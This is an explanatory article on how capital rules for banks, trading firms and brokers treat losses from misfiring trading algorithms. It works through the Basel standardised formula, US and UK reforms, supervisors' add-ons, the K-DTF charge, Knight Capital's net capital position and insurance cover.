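Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before lenders and clients lose anything. HanMag went bankrupt because its misfire cost more than its capital could absorb. Large banks once calculated their minimum capital from their own estimates of what a misfire could cost, but regulators have moved to a formula that depends mainly on size. Firms' estimates are still used in a few other ways, which differ for banks, trading firms and brokers.

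### A charge that rises with size

The standardised approach of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision starts from the *business indicator*, a measure of how much business a bank does. It combines interest and similar income, services, and financial results such as trading, averaged over three years. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. For a bank with a business indicator of €5 billion, the result is

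0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €4 billion = €720 million.

This is the *business indicator component*. The bank then multiplies it by the *internal loss multiplier*, which depends on the *loss component*, defined as 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8).

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is one. For the bank in the example, this would happen if it lost an average of €48 million a year, and it would then hold €720 million. With no recorded losses, its multiplier would be 0.54 and it would hold about €390 million.

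Now suppose that an algorithm misfires and costs the bank €460 million, the same number as Knight's loss in dollars. Spread over ten years and multiplied by 15, the loss adds €690 million to the loss component. This raises the multiplier to 1.23 and the charge by about 23%, or €167 million, until the loss drops out of the ten-year average. If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year, the extra capital costs about €17 million a year, which over the decade adds roughly a third to the original loss.

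A second failure with the same loss within the ten years would raise the charge by less than the first, only about €124 million. The formula also treats one loss of €460 million the same as 460 losses of €1 million, although the 460 losses are much stronger evidence about the quality of a bank's controls.

### What a better kill switch earns

The formula takes no account of controls, so a better kill switch lowers a bank's charge only as its average losses fall. Suppose misfires account for €10 million of the bank's €48 million average annual loss, and a new kill switch halves their cost. After one year, the charge falls by about €2 million. After ten years, when all the old losses have left the average, it is about €23 million lower, which saves shareholders some €2.3 million a year. The avoided losses are by far the better reason to buy the switch, since they come to €5 million a year from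 the first year.

A switch that prevents a rare €460 million misfire reduces the capital charge even less. If the bank has never had such a misfire, its average contains no such loss to remove, so its charge stays the same.

In most large markets the reward is smaller still, because the Basel Committee lets national supervisors set the multiplier at one for every bank. Those banks must still publish their loss history, but it does not change the charge. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Canada counts past losses and Australia does not. The EU's revised Capital Requirements Regulation, which has applied since January 2025, makes the charge equal to the business indicator component. The UK will do the same, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) sets the start date as 1 January 2027, after a year's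 delay caused partly by uncertainty over when other countries would act.

| Jurisdiction | Status in late 2026 | Does the ten-year loss history change the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | In force since January 2023 | No |
| Canada | In force since February 2023 | Yes |
| EU | In force since January 2025 | No |
| UK | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
| US | Proposed in March 2026, final vote due in December | No, but recent losses enter the business indicator |

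The largest US banks currently calculate their capital ratios twice. One calculation includes operational risk, which each bank estimates with its own models. The other has no operational risk charge and usually determines how much capital the bank needs, according to a joint letter from the Bank Policy Institute (2026), a lobby group for large banks, and four other trade associations.

In March 2026 the federal regulators proposed to replace both with a single calculation for the nine largest and most international groups. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes an operational risk charge that scales with business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the resulting risk-weighted assets at about $927 billion.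 Regulators calculate risk-weighted assets by multiplying the charge by 12.5, so the charge is about $74 billion of capital.

The July 2023 US proposal included a loss multiplier. The new proposal drops it but counts operational losses within the business indicator, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Basel III, GSIB Surcharge and Revised Standardized Approach Proposals* (2026). If a $460 million loss were counted in full, it would add about $153 million to the indicator's three-year average and $23 million to $28 million to the capital charge, for three years. Under the Basel multiplier, the bank in the example would hold an extra €167 million for ten years.

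Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, Reuters). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December.

Research by Federal Reserve staff gives some support to the countries that include past losses in the capital calculation. Curti and Migueis found that a bank's past losses help predict its future ones even after allowing for many financial characteristics, probably because they reflect things that are hard to observe, such as the quality of controls. They also found that the number of losses usually predicts better than their size, which is a reason not to use the Basel formula, since it includes only the total amount.

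The argument against counting past losses is that a firm's capital charge can rise after it has fixed the problem that caused them. Citigroup closed the gap in its controls in 2022 by adding a London basket limit eleven days after its trading error, but the UK fines came two years later. Under a multiplier, those fines would raise its charge into the 2030s.

### Why regulators dropped internal models

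The *advanced measurement approach*, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2004, was the one that could reward controls. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could set its minimum capital from its own estimate of the loss it would exceed in one year out of a thousand. The estimate had to draw on the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenario analysis, and an assessment of its business environment and controls. US regulators made the most advanced methods compulsory for the largest banks, according to bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*.

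With such a model, a bank's estimated loss could fall as soon as the bank could show that a safeguard worked. In an earlier example, a firm with one large misfire every two years had a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of about $177 million. If better pre-trade controls halve the number of misfires, the estimate falls to about $100 million, and a bank that used the estimate to set its capital could release the difference.

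But the bank could cut the estimate to $36 million by replacing the Pareto curve with the lognormal one, without changing its trading systems. A supervisor who saw a lower figure would find it hard to tell whether the bank had become safer or had just chosen a more convenient model.

In 2016 the Basel Committee announced that it intended to drop the internal-model approach, broadly because the models were complex and banks' practices varied so widely that their capital ratios were hard to compare, which had weakened confidence in the ratios. The Committee's standard, *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, replaces every earlier method, including the simple ones. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, where they argue that the internal-model rules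 added complexity and burden without matching benefits.

A few large losses reveal little about the tail, so the Committee was probably right. The drawback is that the resulting formula treats a bank with good safeguards the same as a bank of the same size with poor ones. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the US bank regulators, voted for the new proposal but doubts that a complex standardised formula can measure operational risk accurately. He asked for comments on a simpler formula in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals* (Hill, 2026).

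The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) supports removing internal models, but proposes that regulators collect standard facts about each bank's controls, such as test results, unresolved audit findings and near misses, and check whether these predict later losses. At first, this information would not affect capital. The Board promotes methods for measuring operational risk, so it has an interest in the outcome.

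Regulators could add kill-switch drill times to the list, but these would be much less reliable once capital requirements depended on them, because banks would have a reason to run easy drills.

### Supervisors' add-ons

The formula sets only a minimum. Under Pillar 2 of the Basel framework, a bank must also assess how much capital it needs, and its supervisor reviews the assessment and can require more capital. A misfire scenario can be part of this assessment.

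Suppose the €5 billion bank estimates that it needs €850 million of capital for operational risk, of which €200 million comes from a misfire scenario. The formula gives €720 million, so the supervisor might ask for another €130 million. If the bank then adds a limit on total positions that halves the scenario loss, its estimate falls to €750 million and the add-on to €30 million. Cutting the estimate by more than another €30 million would not reduce the capital it must hold any further, because that cannot go below the formula's figure. A real assessment would not just add the scenarios together, since they are unlikely to happen in the same year.

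Because workshop estimates of rare misfires are so uncertain, the supervisor has to judge the workshop as well as the number.

In the UK, the PRA calls its add-on Pillar 2A. It is revising the rules in two phases, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar 2A Phase 1*. The first takes effect with the new formula on 1 January 2027, and the second will review the methods for specific risks. The PRA is also withdrawing its guidance on the internal models that some banks now use, as PwC notes. After that, the add-on will be the main way for a misfire scenario to affect those banks' capital requirements.

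SS5/18 sets no capital requirement for algorithmic trading, but the PRA expects firms to include algorithmic trading and its risks in the design of their stress tests, and to test it separately where appropriate. Because banks use stress tests to judge how much capital they need, supervisors can use this expectation to bring the risk of a misfire into a bank's capital figure indirectly. A bank that has never modelled a misfire would have trouble justifying its absence from the capital assessment.

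### US stress tests

The Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test on large banks and uses the results to set a *stress capital buffer* on top of each bank's minimum capital requirement. The test includes operational losses, but the Federal Reserve projects them with its own model, so a bank cannot change its buffer by submitting a misfire scenario. It can use such a scenario in its own capital plan, which supervisors review.

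The buffer and the proposed new charge partly cover the same losses. Aiken and colleagues expected the March proposal to raise requirements for operational and trading risks, and the planned stress test changes to lower them by a similar amount. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to the stress test on 30 September.

The banks argue that the overlap remains. The Bank Policy Institute calculates that eight of the largest banking groups would hold operational risk capital equal to 20.9% of their revenue, counting both the charge and the buffer. Their operational losses in 2008, the worst year on record, were 15.5% of revenue, and the banks booked many of those losses over several later years. The institute asks regulators to apply the 12% rate to the whole business indicator, which would cut risk-weighted assets by $272 billion.

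The comparison is weaker than it looks because it averages eight banks, while each bank's capital has to cover its own worst year. Knight's loss in one morning was roughly a third of its 2011 revenue of about $1.4 billion. Knight was much smaller and less diversified than these banks, but an industry average is a poor guide to what one firm can lose.

### Trading firms and the charge on daily flow

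Most principal trading firms are not banks, so the Basel formula does not apply to them. The EU has had a separate capital regime for investment firms since June 2021, and the UK a similar one since January 2022. The largest firms follow bank rules instead. Every other firm that trades with its own money must hold the highest of three amounts: €750,000 (£750,000 in the UK), a quarter of its annual fixed costs, and the sum of several charges known as K-factors.

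One of these, K-DTF, is a charge on *daily trading flow*, equal to 0.1% of the average daily value of the firm's share and other cash trades plus 0.01% for derivatives. The average covers a six-month period that ended three months earlier. EU legislators intended the charge to cover the operational risk of trading in large volumes. It is therefore the nearest thing in either regime to a capital charge on algorithmic trading, although it applies in the same way to trades placed by hand.

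The K-DTF charge is small compared with what a faulty algorithm can lose. A firm that trades €2 billion of shares a day has a K-DTF of €2 million, and a fault that loses €5,000 a second would use that up in under seven minutes. The charge also rises very little after a mistaken trade. If the firm traded €1.4 billion of shares by mistake one morning, as Citigroup did, its six-month average of daily trading would rise by about €11 million and its charge by about €11,000.

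Other K-factors cover the market risk of the positions a firm holds, and for many trading firms they are probably much larger. But they depend on positions the firm has already taken, so they don't require capital in advance for positions a misfiring algorithm might create.

Safeguards matter more in the firm's own assessment. UK firms must identify the serious harm their business could cause to clients, markets or themselves, assess how much their controls reduce it, and hold capital for the remaining harm if that amount exceeds the standard charge. EU firms have a comparable duty. Suppose a firm's fastest algorithm can send €500,000 of orders a second and staff would take five minutes to stop it. The firm would have €150 million of orders to unwind and, at Knight's cost of about 7%, would lose €10.5 million. An automatic limit of €25 million on the position would reduce the loss to €1.75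 million. The FCA would want evidence that the limit works, and the firm's best evidence would be a record of drills.

No rule described here requires a firm to hold capital specifically because it trades with algorithms. RTS 6 and the American principles for futures exchanges contain no such requirement. The "capital thresholds" in the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 limit a broker's trading but do not require it to hold more capital.

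### What Knight had to hold

As a US broker-dealer, Knight was subject to the SEC's net capital rule, Rule 15c3-1, which aims to ensure that a broker can pay its customers and other creditors promptly if it has to close. The broker starts with its capital, leaves out assets it could not sell quickly, and deducts a percentage, known as a *haircut*, from the value of the securities it holds. The remainder must exceed a minimum based on the broker's debts or on what its customers owe it.

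The rule has no component for operational risk, so before the market opened on 1 August 2012 Knight did not have to hold any capital against a router malfunction. Once the router had built up its positions, the haircut applied in full. The haircut for ordinary shares is 15% of the larger of the long and short sides, plus 15% of the part of the smaller side that exceeds a quarter of the larger. Knight was long about $3.5 billion and short about $3.15 billion, so the deduction on those positions alone would have been about $866 million, on top of the trading loss. That gave Knight a strong reason to sell quickly, even at a bad price.

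A bank-style capital charge would have helped Knight only a little. With revenue as a rough substitute for Knight's business indicator, the Basel formula gives about $180 million, some 40% of what the firm lost. A requirement large enough to cover the whole loss would have been very expensive for a firm of its size, and a working limit on the router would have been far cheaper protection.

### Insurance

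Under the old internal models, a bank could use insurance to reduce its operational risk charge by up to 20%, even before any loss occurred. The standardised approach gives credit only for payouts the bank has already received. If an insurer paid back €100 million of the €460 million lost in the misfire, the charge in the earlier example would rise by €136 million instead of €167 million. Where the multiplier is one, the payout does not change the charge.

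An insurance policy may not cover losses from a misfiring algorithm. Professional liability insurance generally covers claims from clients and other outsiders, and insurance against employee crime does not normally cover honest mistakes. A firm that wants cover for its own trading losses needs to check the wording on software faults, typing errors and the cost of closing positions, and to ask how fast the insurer will pay. Knight needed new money within days and raised $400 million by selling most of the company to a group of investors.
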